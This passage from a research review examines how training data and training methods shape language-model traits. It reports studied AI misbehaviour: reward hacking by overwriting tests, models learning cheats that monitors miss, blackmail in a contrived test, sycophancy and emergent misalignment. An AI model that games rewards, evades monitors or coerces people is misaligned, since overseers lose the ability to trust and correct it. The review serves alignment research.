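Data on more practical topics had a similar effect. Sixty-two questions about business and finance, such as how to set prices or forecast revenue, produced about three quarters of the shift. Fifty answers on workplace policy, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved the model left about 90 percent as far as the left-leaning economics answers did.

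Style alone can carry a trait. In one comparison, two datasets gave the same accurate advice on food safety, but one was written in the voice of a wellness magazine and described food as "clean" and "contaminated." Training on the plain version made the model slightly less credulous about health claims, while training on the wellness version made it much more credulous. After the wellness version, the model also pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions, and its score for doing so fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Rewriting the economics answers in the usual tone of a chatbot weakened the political shift. This fits the idea of an implied speaker, since a chatbot's tone suggests the assistant the model already plays. However, Graham and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism.

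Correctness is hard to define for such data. A fair-minded economist could defend each answer, but not the claim that all 200 together represent the state of economics. Similarly, every claim in a dataset of supplement advertising had research support, but the answers left out whatever would not help sell the product. A fact-checker who correctly approves each sentence will still miss the slant, because it comes from which facts were included.

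### What inspection would have caught

The experiments differ in what carries the trait, and therefore in what an inspector would have to look at.

| Training data | What carries the trait | Effect on other models | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest code | Written reasoning about passing tests | Present, but depends on how much the model already cheats | Reading the reasoning |
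| Lists of numbers | The teacher's statistical fingerprint | Mostly absent unless the models are related | Knowing which model wrote the data, and under what prompt |
| Bird names, dishes and economics answers | An implied speaker | Present, with varying strength | Reading many examples together |

A reviewer who read the reasoning behind the honest code would have noticed how often it mentioned the tests. It is unknown whether removing those passages would have prevented the extra cheating. Anyone who reads twenty of the bird-name or dish examples in a row will easily see the pattern, but it is harder to foresee that training on old bird names will change a model's answers about the telegraph.

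Reading the owl numbers does not reveal the trait they carry. Comparing them with numbers from a neutral copy of the teacher might show that some appear too often, but not that the difference is related to owls. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the study published in *Nature*, therefore recommends that safety evaluations also examine where models and their training data come from.

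Developers can also try to preview the effect of fine-tuning by putting training examples in the prompt. Graham and colleagues did this with five examples, then asked the original model about other subjects. Its answers usually shifted in the same direction as they later did after fine-tuning, but not as far, and the extreme outputs did not appear. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that examples in the prompt can make a model adopt some personas, such as those of US presidents, but that the bird names, German cities and Israeli dishes had no such effect, so a preview would have given developers false reassurance about the bird names.

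The other option is to examine the model after training. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that when researchers fine-tune a whole model to show a persona in one domain, the rate at which the persona appears there often predicts the rate in other domains. This helps a developer who already knows which persona to look for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that doesn't require that knowledge. It compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and simple tools are enough to reveal what the training data was about. But if a model trained on bird names also starts to act as if it were in the 19th century, a trace that points to birds would not by itself reveal that change.

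## What filtering and rebalancing the data can repair

A developer who finds an unwanted trait in a model can change the training data and train again. This has worked in some of the cases above. Leaving out about 11,000 prompts reduced Tülu 3's false denials, and moving the coin in 2 percent of the levels mostly stopped an agent from ignoring it. But in a 2026 study of OLMo 3, an open language model, Rosser and Lee removed the examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour, and this usually worked no better than removing examples at random.

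### Four ways to change a training set

Data curation covers four operations, and they suit different failures.

| Operation | Failures it could address | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Removing examples | Traits, cues or dangerous knowledge that come from a limited set of examples | Dropping the prompts that teach a model to push back |
| Reweighting examples | Rare facts or groups that common ones crowd out | Sampling pictures of waterbirds on land more often |
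| Adding examples | Missing facts, and rules or goals that fit all the existing data | A star at the top left, or an identity bridge for reversed facts |
| Rewriting examples | Traits that come from style or from the model that wrote the answers | Putting a wellness magazine's advice in plain language |

As in the stars and moons example, removing or reweighting examples can't rule out a rule that fits all of them. Ruling it out requires adding an example the rule doesn't fit, or changing the answer to an existing example so that the rule no longer fits it.

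### Removing the examples that seem responsible

OLMo 3 has a mid-training stage between pre-training and post-training, which uses 100 billion tokens, mostly mathematics, code, instructions and written reasoning. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of good answers. Rosser and Lee ran a small version of this step by fine-tuning the mid-trained model with 7 billion parameters on 25,000 examples, about 1 percent of the original data.

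They chose seven behaviours that set the fine-tuned model apart from the mid-trained one: using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked all 25,000 examples by how much each seemed to contribute, using four kinds of method:

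- A language model read each example and scored it.
- A probe, which is a simple classifier, looked for the behaviour in the model's activations.
- An activation method checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on an example in the same direction as on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- EKFAC, the most expensive method in computing time, used gradients to estimate each example's influence.

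They removed the top 10 percent of examples, retrained the model and tested it on 100 questions per behaviour, then repeated this with the top 25 percent. For every behaviour except refusal, this was generally no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Only about 50 of the examples contain the word "valid" together with a word like "feelings", yet models retrained without the 2,500 highest-ranked examples told users their feelings were valid as often as before. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but in that case retraining had barely turned the model into an assistant, and it scored like the mid-trained model on everything else.

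Training on coding problems alone, or on reasoning and science problems alone, still produced every behaviour except refusal, though the model used bold text and validated feelings less often. The model refused again when the researchers mixed the coding problems with the examples ranked highest for refusal.

Rewriting the training data to remove the markers for bold text did not change how many of the retrained model's answers used bold. A commenter's quick replication suggested that removing bold from the right examples does help, so the original result may depend on details of the setup.

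The ranking methods themselves were of some use. As a control, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Training on such advice can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Each method then removed 6,000 of the 12,000 examples.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
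|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EKFAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0.00% |

The control is a much easier problem than the OLMo data, where it isn't clear that any particular examples are to blame. Half of the control's examples were bad, the bad ones all came from one source, and a careful reader would have objected to their advice, so removing them is close to label cleaning.

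### Behaviours that fine-tuning only brings out

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through many small influences spread across the whole dataset, in which case no single tenth of the data is responsible. Or the model may have learned them before fine-tuning, as part of how an assistant behaves, and fine-tuning on almost any assistant data triggers them.

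Commenters on the study objected that removing examples from the fine-tuning set leaves many similar ones in OLMo's mid-training data, much of which resembles the fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee agree that this is likely. Mid-training included the Tülu 3 data, which Ai2 reused when building the fine-tuning set.

Some of their tests support this explanation. When they made the mid-trained model begin its reasoning with "Okay," some behaviours became as common as they were after fine-tuning. A gap remained for bold text, validating feelings and refusal. In another test, they cut off the fully trained model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue. That model usually produced the behaviour too, except for refusal and validating feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught.

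Validating feelings therefore fits the second explanation poorly, because filtering failed even though fine-tuning had apparently taught the behaviour. The researchers also repeated the filtering for this behaviour and for both-sides answers, starting from the model before mid-training. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, so earlier exposure may explain part of the failure, but probably not all of it.

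The small scale of the fine-tuning also limits what the study can show. By the researchers' measure, the mid-trained model gave a usable assistant's answer 14.5 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for their fine-tuned model and 98 percent for the published OLMo 3 model. Their fine-tuning therefore mainly changed how often the model acted like an assistant at all. A longer run on all the data might teach more behaviours that filtering could remove.

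### Replacing answers instead of dropping them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports a case in which removing data failed but replacing it worked. The researchers fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's data. When Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the answers, the resulting model expressed doubt that the year was 2026 while summarising recent documents, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Neither trait persisted when the researchers used OLMo's own training answers to the same prompts.

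For 734 of the prompts, Gemini's answer or OLMo's mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with OLMo's on just these prompts removed the confusion about the year, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The pattern was the same for blackmail, with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

Without those prompts, the training set contains little about how to treat dates, so the model applies related habits from Gemini's other answers. Including OLMo's answers to those prompts teaches the model a different way to treat dates. Google DeepMind considered seven hypotheses about why filtering fails but could not determine whether the traits return through milder examples or through a general impression of the assistant's character. Subliminal learning is unlikely to be the cause because the two Gemini models started from different parameters.

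In an earlier post, Google DeepMind found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning together, not from reinforcement learning. If so, curation matters most for Gemini in those two stages, though other model families may differ.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pre-training

Filtering has worked much better for knowledge, when developers do it before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a long list, which removed 8.42 percent of the pre-training documents. A more selective filter, used late in training, ran the flagged documents through a small classifier and kept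 the harmless ones.

Filtering did not noticeably harm the models' general abilities. When the models could not compare the possible answers, the filtered ones did no better than chance on questions about the dangerous material. They also resisted later attempts to teach them this material, through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safeguards added after pre-training failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

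Filtering out dangerous material deliberately creates the same kind of gap in coverage that leaves models ignorant of obscure birthdays. It does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the dangerous questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried rewriting documents instead of removing them. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce versions with false information about biological threats, then mixed these into the last part of training. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and the filtered models often scored higher on the dangerous questions after training on the false documents. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well on multiple-choice questions. They also note that the false claims did not form a coherent picture.

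Earlier studies that filtered toxic text from pre-training data sometimes produced models that were easier to trick into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering is suited to removing precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents. A tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

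### Adding examples of good behaviour

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on the behaviour of AI systems. Many texts on the internet, from novels to accurate research papers, describe AI that deceives people or seizes power. A model trained on these texts may learn to predict that an AI assistant will behave that way.

The researchers used the same unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model as a baseline and compared it with three others. They removed most discussion of AI from the first model's training data. For the other two, they kept all the original text and added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved well in the documents for one model and badly in those for the other. The researchers gave the models questions with two options. In one question, an AI designing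 its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the designing AI's own goals. The table gives each model's share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Pre-training data | Questions covered by the added documents | Questions not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
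| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it, while the filtered data contained almost nothing about how an AI should act when the stakes are high.

All the models then had the same post-training. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose the misaligned option 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on documents about aligned AI. Without that prompt, the rate after post-training was 13.2 percent when the documents were added throughout training and 15.2 percent when they were added only in the last 1 percent of base-model training. Developers may therefore be able to get most of the benefit without starting from scratch. Adding the documents lowered average scores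 across seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

For each question in the middle column, the training data included about 2,800 documents describing similar situations, so those scores partly reflect what the model had read about that very choice. The last column is better evidence because it has no such overlap. But picking the right one of two options is far easier than behaving well over a long task, and a model can know what an aligned AI would do without being aligned itself. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run for each condition. They also found that the added documents did not protect a model from emergent misalignment when they later fine-tuned it on harmful data.

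### Sampling tasks evenly

Reweighting makes better use of existing examples. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studies a world model, which predicts the next frames of video from what has happened so far and the action an agent takes. Its predictions can look convincing and still be wrong. In Pong, for instance, the ball may jump back into play after a point.

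Hansen and Wang trained a video-prediction model on recordings of 200 simulated tasks, such as video games and moving objects with a robot arm. Episodes differed greatly in length, so 20 tasks supplied 26 percent of the frames and another 20 supplied only 0.7 percent. They then continued training with equal sampling from every task. This reduced the squared error of the predicted video by roughly 18 percent (0.88 decibels) and made the predictions depend more on the agent's actions. Changing the sampling worked better than changing the weights in the loss.

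On ten tasks that the model had never seen, sampling the data evenly did not improve the predicted video. With or without even sampling, the predictions were about 12.5 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. After fine-tuning on 50 recordings of human play per task, they were 3.9 decibels better than repeating that frame.

The content of the new recordings mattered too. Adding recordings in which the agent did nothing made the predicted video look far better, but it lowered the model's score for planning actions to 0.16 out of 1, from 0.28 for the evenly sampled model without new recordings. Adding recordings of human play raised the score to 0.36. The model has only 350 million parameters, and Hansen and Wang have not tested the method on larger models or real robots.

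### Debugging preference data

After supervised fine-tuning, developers often use preference training, which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a harmful side effect of this step in OLMo 2. Before preference training, the model refused to write a message spreading lies about a competitor. Afterwards, it often complied with such requests if they included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

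The researchers used a probe to find the pairs that pushed the model in this direction, then changed the data and retrained. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked of 378,000 pairs cut harmful answers by 63 percent. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78 percent but slightly reduced mathematics performance. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out those from the four worst models cut harmful answers by 84 percent.

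Many of the top-ranked pairs look mislabelled, because the accepted answer complies with an explicit or abusive request and the rejected one refuses. Insofar as they are mislabelled, the repair is label cleaning, and clean data would have prevented the failure. People may reasonably disagree about others, such as a highly ranked pair that favours a poem mocking a public figure's looks over a refusal.

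Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found a similar problem with OLMo 3's preference data. Training on it made three models with 7 to 32 billion parameters less likely to refuse harmful requests, and training on Tülu 3's preference data had the same effect on a 70-billion-parameter model. Some pairs reward the model for complying with a request because it is set in a fictional world without ethics. This team also works at Goodfire, whose *Predictive Data Debugging* uses the results to promote Silico, the company's platform for developing models. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in showing that such tools work.

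Their method breaks the model's activations down into features that roughly correspond to concepts, then checks which features are more common in the accepted answers. This predicted the overall changes in the model's behaviour with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect prediction, but was less accurate for particular kinds of prompt, with an R² of 0.58. It also found problems that people would be unlikely to test for, including a set of stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

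The researchers could not fix every problem they found. They removed examples of questionable fan fiction from the preference data, but preference training still tended to make the model write more of it. The data for the earlier supervised fine-tuning contained far more of these stories. They also tried to stop the model from flattering people who asked nonsensical physics questions, but the reduction was too small to be statistically reliable. The model had already scored high on general tests of flattery before preference training.

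Formatting was easier to change. When Bhalla and colleagues left out the words and symbols that a classifier associated with a style, such as bold text or tables, the style became about as rare as it had been before preference training. This is compatible with Rosser and Lee's failure with bold text because the aims differed. Bhalla and colleagues wanted to undo what one stage of training had added and did not try to remove formatting that the model had learned earlier.

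### When removal works

These cases suggest that removing data works best when developers can identify the source of a behaviour and the model has not already learned it. The table compares this rule with the results.

| Behaviour or knowledge | Identifiable source? | Already learned? | Result of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment from financial advice | Yes | No | Eliminated |
| Weapons-related biology | Yes | No | Down to chance on one test |
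| Refusal in OLMo 3 | Yes | No | Reduced |
| Harmful compliance in OLMo 2 | Yes | No | Reduced by 63% |
| Questionable fan fiction | Only partly | Yes | No reliable reduction |
| Both-sides answers | No | Apparently | No better than random |
| Validating feelings | Only partly | Perhaps partly | No better than random |
| Gemini's confusion about the year | Yes | Apparently not | Almost no effect |

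The rule fits most cases, but not Gemini's confusion about the year. The researchers knew which prompts mattered, and the base model did not show the confusion after training on other answers. Filtering still failed to remove it, apparently because the remaining answers came from the same model and led back to the same behaviour. In the experiment with financial advice, only ordinary conversations remained after filtering. A developer therefore also has to consider what a model would learn from the remaining data.

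The OLMo 2 results support the same conclusion. Leaving out whole sources worked better than leaving out the worst individual pairs, though it may also have removed more data.

This may also be why filtering suits knowledge better than behaviour. A model trained without any text about a virus cannot recall facts about it, which is all the filter is meant to achieve. But if the filter removes text about AIs facing shutdown, the model will still do something when it faces shutdown, and what it does will depend on everything else it has learned. Adding examples of what to do instead gives the model relevant behaviour to learn from.

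## What changing the training procedure can repair

Developers can also keep every example and change how the model learns from it. For example, training models to predict earlier words from later ones taught them to answer reversed questions that models with ordinary training failed to answer. Other changes to training target reliance on spurious cues, forgotten facts and unwanted habits. Several come from work on reward hacking, where the reward is flawed, but some also help when every label is correct.

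### Training for the worst group

An early method of this kind is Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues proposed in 2019 in the paper that introduced Waterbirds. They replaced the average loss with the loss of whichever of the four bird-and-background groups is doing worst:

L(θ) = max(ℓ₁(θ), ℓ₂(θ), ℓ₃(θ), ℓ₄(θ))

Suppose a model's loss is 3 on pictures of waterbirds on land and 0.1 on every other group. Waterbirds on land make up only 1.2 percent of the pictures, so the average loss is about 0.13. Cutting their loss from 3 to 1 lowers the average by about 0.02 but the worst-group loss by 2.

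The new objective makes little difference to a network that can memorize its training set. Once the network classifies every training picture correctly, all four losses are close to zero, and so is their maximum. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularization to stop the model from fitting its training data too closely, such as heavily penalizing large weights or ending training early. On the celebrity portraits, Group DRO alone left worst-group accuracy at 41.1 percent. Adding a heavy weight penalty raised it to 86.7 percent and lowered average accuracy by about one point. The same combination raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 84.6 percent.

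Group DRO also needs each training example to be labeled with its group. For Waterbirds, this means recording the background as well as the bird, so someone must already suspect that the background is a problem. Nobody can list all such groups for the text on the web.

### Training against common wrong answers

When common facts displace rarer ones, CoDA corrects for it as the model answers, without retraining. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, instead continue training a base model so that the common but wrong answer becomes less likely. Their example is a model that answers "red" when asked about a less common brand's blue shoes. PretrainRL works in three steps:

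1. It asks the model many questions of the same type and collects the 20 wrong answers that come up most often.
2. It pairs the right answer to each question with five wrong ones drawn at random from that list.
3. It trains on these pairs with a preference loss, and on the right answers with the ordinary next-word loss.

Write π for the probability that the model now gives an answer and π₀ for the probability it gave before this training. The loss for one pair is

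−log σ(β · [log(π(right)/π₀(right)) − log(π(wrong)/π₀(wrong))]) + λ · (next-word loss)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β and λ are constants. The first term depends only on how the two answers have changed relative to each other. Halving the probability of "red" therefore lowers it exactly as much as doubling the probability of "blue". A model can satisfy this term by making "red" less likely and giving that probability to "green". The second term prevents this by rewarding the right answer directly.

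The table shows the percentage of correct answers on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about obscure subjects.

| Model | Before | Preference loss only | Next-word loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 13.1 | 9.7 | 30.0 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 16.3 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 23.7 | 15.7 | 13.4 | 50.2 |

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 19.4 to 63.4 percent. For the two smaller Qwen3 models, the next-word loss alone accounts for about 70 percent of the gain. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this part amounts to showing the model rare facts more often, which is data curation. The remaining 8 to 10 points come from the change of objective. The Llama results can't be divided this way because each loss on its own made that model worse.

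These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on other facts, because the researchers trained on the PopQA questions, repeated three times, and describe no separate test questions. The training also weakened some other abilities. The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 71.8 to 66.1 on a set of difficult reasoning tasks and from 83.6 to 81.0 on school mathematics, though it rose by almost three points on harder mathematics.

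It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from facts the models had already stored. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model was asked what Yungay is the capital of. Before training, it ranked the right answer, "Yungay Province", 29th among its guesses, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. They take this as a trace of memory, but a model could also have put that answer together from the question.

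### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions that accompany the training examples. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on data that taught both a useful skill and a bad habit. They added a request for the bad habit to each training prompt and left the request out when they tested the models. If the training data contained code that cheats on tests, the request might be for a program that works only on the provided test.

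Inoculation could work because it lowers the training loss on the bad habit. The loss for prompt x and answer y is −log p(y | x), and inoculation replaces x with a prompt x′ that already makes the habit likely. If the model would cheat 5 percent of the time under the ordinary prompt and 90 percent of the time under the new one, the loss on the choice to cheat falls from 3.0 to 0.1. The model has little left to learn about cheating, but it can still learn the skill. This fits the finding that the requests which most reliably brought out the habit before training also tended to be the best inoculations.

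Two of the four experiments used correct labels. In one, a model learned to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. The researchers selected reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and the others 2 or less. They then tested the model on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model in a prompt that reviews about ambiance have higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Prompts that named an irrelevant feature, such as shoe size, did much worse.

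In the other case, users proposed solutions to arithmetic problems, and the model praised them and confirmed the answer. The users were always right, so every reply was correct, but the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. Telling it during training to behave as if the solution was correct reduced this tendency. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" in that instruction made it much less effective.

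*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) repeated the arithmetic experiment on larger models, using a version of inoculation that also mixes in ordinary examples. This method reduced the share of wrong answers that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model endorsed from 29.8 to 17.7 percent. For a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, the share barely changed, from 14.9 to 14.7 percent.

Inoculation seems less dependable in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training examples. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated almost every time while training with the inoculating instruction, and hardly ever once the researchers removed it. But *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found only partial and inconsistent protection on coding tasks. It also found that a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model reduced cheating,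 but largely by preventing useful learning, since accuracy stayed within three points of the original model's.

In recontextualization, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. This trains the model to behave well even when the prompt would let it cheat. The method reverses the perfect-labels experiment, which, before training, removed a prompt that encouraged cheating. Azarbal and colleagues, who proposed recontextualization, report that it reduces the exploitation of flawed rewards without changing the rewards.

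### Behaviour that depends on the prompt

A model that behaves well without the inoculation prompt may have learned to misbehave only when the prompt is there. Any sentence that appears in every training example can become a condition for whatever the model learns, good or bad. If the test omits that sentence, the bad behaviour will seem to have faded, even if the sentence had nothing to do with it. Africa and Holmes cite 2026 work that attributes part of inoculation's apparent effect to this. In that work, varying the wording of the prompt often brought back the wanted behaviour, but it tended to bring back some of the unwanted behaviour too.

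This is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wichers and colleagues also tried unrelated instructions, such as not to write any code in C#, and these worked much less well than requests for the bad habit.

But the misaligned behavior can return. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The copies still gave misaligned answers under some harmless system prompts. The original GPT-4.1 and copies trained on secure code did not do so under the same prompts.

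A user can also bring out the bad behaviour by typing the inoculation prompt. When Africa and Holmes tried this on models inoculated against harmful advice and similar traits, between 12 and 32 percent of answers were misaligned in the informative cases. They propose replacing the English request with an invented token, which developers teach to the model beforehand and remove before release. This lowered the rate to at most 8 percent. Their tests suggest that the bad behaviour is still in the model but much harder to bring out. The token failed against sycophancy and harassment, and it made OLMo lose some of the useful behaviour in the training data.

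Developers can also inoculate a model earlier, between pre-training and fine-tuning. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), doing this before fine-tuning on risky advice reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 49 to 21 percent on questions similar to the fine-tuning data, and from 41 to 17 percent on other subjects. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about equally well on other subjects.

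### Penalties during reinforcement learning

The most direct way to discourage cheating is to detect it during training and subtract points. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. They built three tasks with flawed rewards and trained the model ten times under each condition:

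- In a coding task, the model could overwrite the function that tested its program.
- In a medical chat, it earned partial credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis.
- In a biography task, it earned points for the number of facts, so that inventing some could pay.

In earlier work by the same team, with three runs per method, penalties from a simple probe seemed almost completely effective, and inoculation gave incomplete protection. In the new coding experiments, most runs penalized by a probe or a language-model judge still ended in cheating, because the models learned to cheat in ways these monitors missed.

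The rewards show when cheating pays. A correct program earned 3.5 points and a wrong one that ran earned 0.5, while a penalty cost 3. Suppose a monitor is right 90 percent of the time and its mistakes are random. A cheat then earns 3.5 points one time in ten and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.8 on average. If the model solves a share s of the problems honestly, an honest attempt earns on average

3.2s + 0.2(1 − s) = 0.2 + 3s

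which allows for penalties on innocent answers. At a success rate of 35 percent this is 1.25 points, so honesty pays better. The two are equal at 20 percent, which is about where the model started on the standard problems.

This helps explain why easier problems reduced cheating. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60 percent of runs on a set where the model could initially solve about half the problems. Raising the penalty could backfire. With the heaviest penalties, which increased with the monitor's suspicion, 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

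Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with more sensitive monitors and, in some versions, a more capable judge. With this combination, the model in the medical chat agreed with wrong diagnoses only as often as a model trained without the flawed reward. In the biography task, a better judge cut cheating by 86 percentage points, but a probe cut it by only 9. They conclude that no method fully prevented reward hacking without reducing performance somewhat.

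### Confining what an example can change

Gradient routing, introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024), limits which parameters each training example can change. Developers can use it to direct unwanted behaviour into one part of a network and then delete that part. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the largest tests of the method in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Their version, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons to a trained model, one to keep and one to discard.

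1. A monitor checks each answer the model writes in training. If the monitor flags the answer as a cheat, only the neurons to be discarded learn from it, with twice the usual weight.
2. Both sets learn from all the other answers, including cheats that the monitor misses.
3. In between, the model trains with only the neurons it will keep, usually on a separate task where cheating is impossible.
4. After training, the developers delete the other set.

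The monitor never changes the reward, so the model earns no extra reward by avoiding detection. The researchers also had to change the optimizer. Adam rescales each parameter's step, which would have largely cancelled the extra weight on flagged answers, so they based the rescaling on gradients without that weighting.

The researchers tested GRAFT on Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. The model had to solve number puzzles and return the code that checked its answers. It could cheat by making the check trivial, removing a rule or changing the puzzle, but the monitor recognised only the first kind of cheating. When the researchers penalised the cheats the monitor caught, the model stopped using them but removed a rule in about 26 percent of its answers. With GRAFT, the model made the check trivial in up to 38 percent of answers during training, but almost all cheating disappeared once the researchers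 deleted the extra neurons. Its success rate on puzzles where cheating was impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers used the same procedure without routing, the model still cheated about 22 percent of the time.

The undetected cheats may never have taken hold partly because the model already earned full reward from detected ones and had little reward to gain from exploring others. That cannot explain the results of a second experiment, in which Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters learned from a fixed set of coding sessions by other models. Half the sessions involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled as cheating. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30 percent of the time. Ward and colleagues note that ignoring a user's instruction is not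 always desirable. They also trained only one model per method, and without the prompt to cheat, most methods had similarly low cheating rates.

Routing can also remove useful skills. Since both sets of neurons learn from honest answers, some of the skill may end up in the set that developers delete. When Africa and Holmes tried GRAFT on a coding task with Gemma, the finished model wrote correct programs 32 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent after inoculation with added ordinary examples.

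### What developers must know in advance

All these methods need some information about the failure, but they need different amounts.

| Method | What developers must supply | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | The group of every training example | Image classifiers and an early language model |
| PretrainRL | The right answer for each fact | 14 billion parameters |
| Inoculation prompting | A description of the unwanted behaviour | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview |
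| Penalties | A monitor that is hard to fool | 8 billion parameters |
| Gradient routing | A monitor that catches some cases | 32 billion parameters |

Inoculation prompting is the only one of these methods known to have been used in training deployed models. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup against misaligned generalisation in Claude Mythos Preview. This shows that the method is practical at that scale, but not how those models would have behaved without it.

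Recontextualization also requires developers to name the behaviour, though their description may not need to be exact. In the midtraining experiment, inoculating a model against misuse or rogue behaviour also made it less misaligned after training on risky advice.

Group DRO and gradient routing can act only on failures that show up in the training examples. If every waterbird were on water, the group of waterbirds on land would be empty. In the original CoinRun levels, no monitor could have distinguished an agent seeking the coin from one running to the wall. Inoculation can help in such cases because the prompt adds information that the examples lack. None of the restaurant reviews contradicted the rule about ambiance, but the researchers knew the rule and could describe it in a sentence.

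## The case for and against moving effort from data to learning dynamics

Work on data and work on training procedures compete for the same researchers and computing time. One argument for moving effort to learning dynamics has three premises and a conclusion:

- Serious failures survive correct labels.
- More label cleaning cannot remove them.
- How a model learns decides what remains.
- Alignment effort should therefore move from data to learning dynamics.

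Some failures clearly persist when the labels are correct, but it is less certain that the serious ones do. The clearest cases, such as the CoinRun agent, are small systems that researchers built to demonstrate such failures. In OLMo 2, many of the preference pairs behind the harmful compliance look mislabelled. Sam Bowman writes in Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) that misalignment in real models generally seems to come from understandable errors in training strategy. Bowman expects the fix in easy cases to be as simple as redesigning a reward or removing some badly labelled data.

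The claim about label cleaning is true by definition, since a dataset without wrong labels has nothing to clean. But moving the coin in a few training levels is also work on data, and it mostly fixed the CoinRun agent's behavior. The conclusion covers all work on data, so it depends on the claim that how a model learns determines which failures remain.

### What the data mix decides

That claim leaves out the data mix, which can also determine which of two rules a model learns, as it did when small models learned to turn statements into questions. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small transformers to judge whether brackets are correctly nested, as in "(())". The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by only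 counting the brackets. Testing a model on the omitted sequences showed which rule it had learned, because a model that only counts accepts them.

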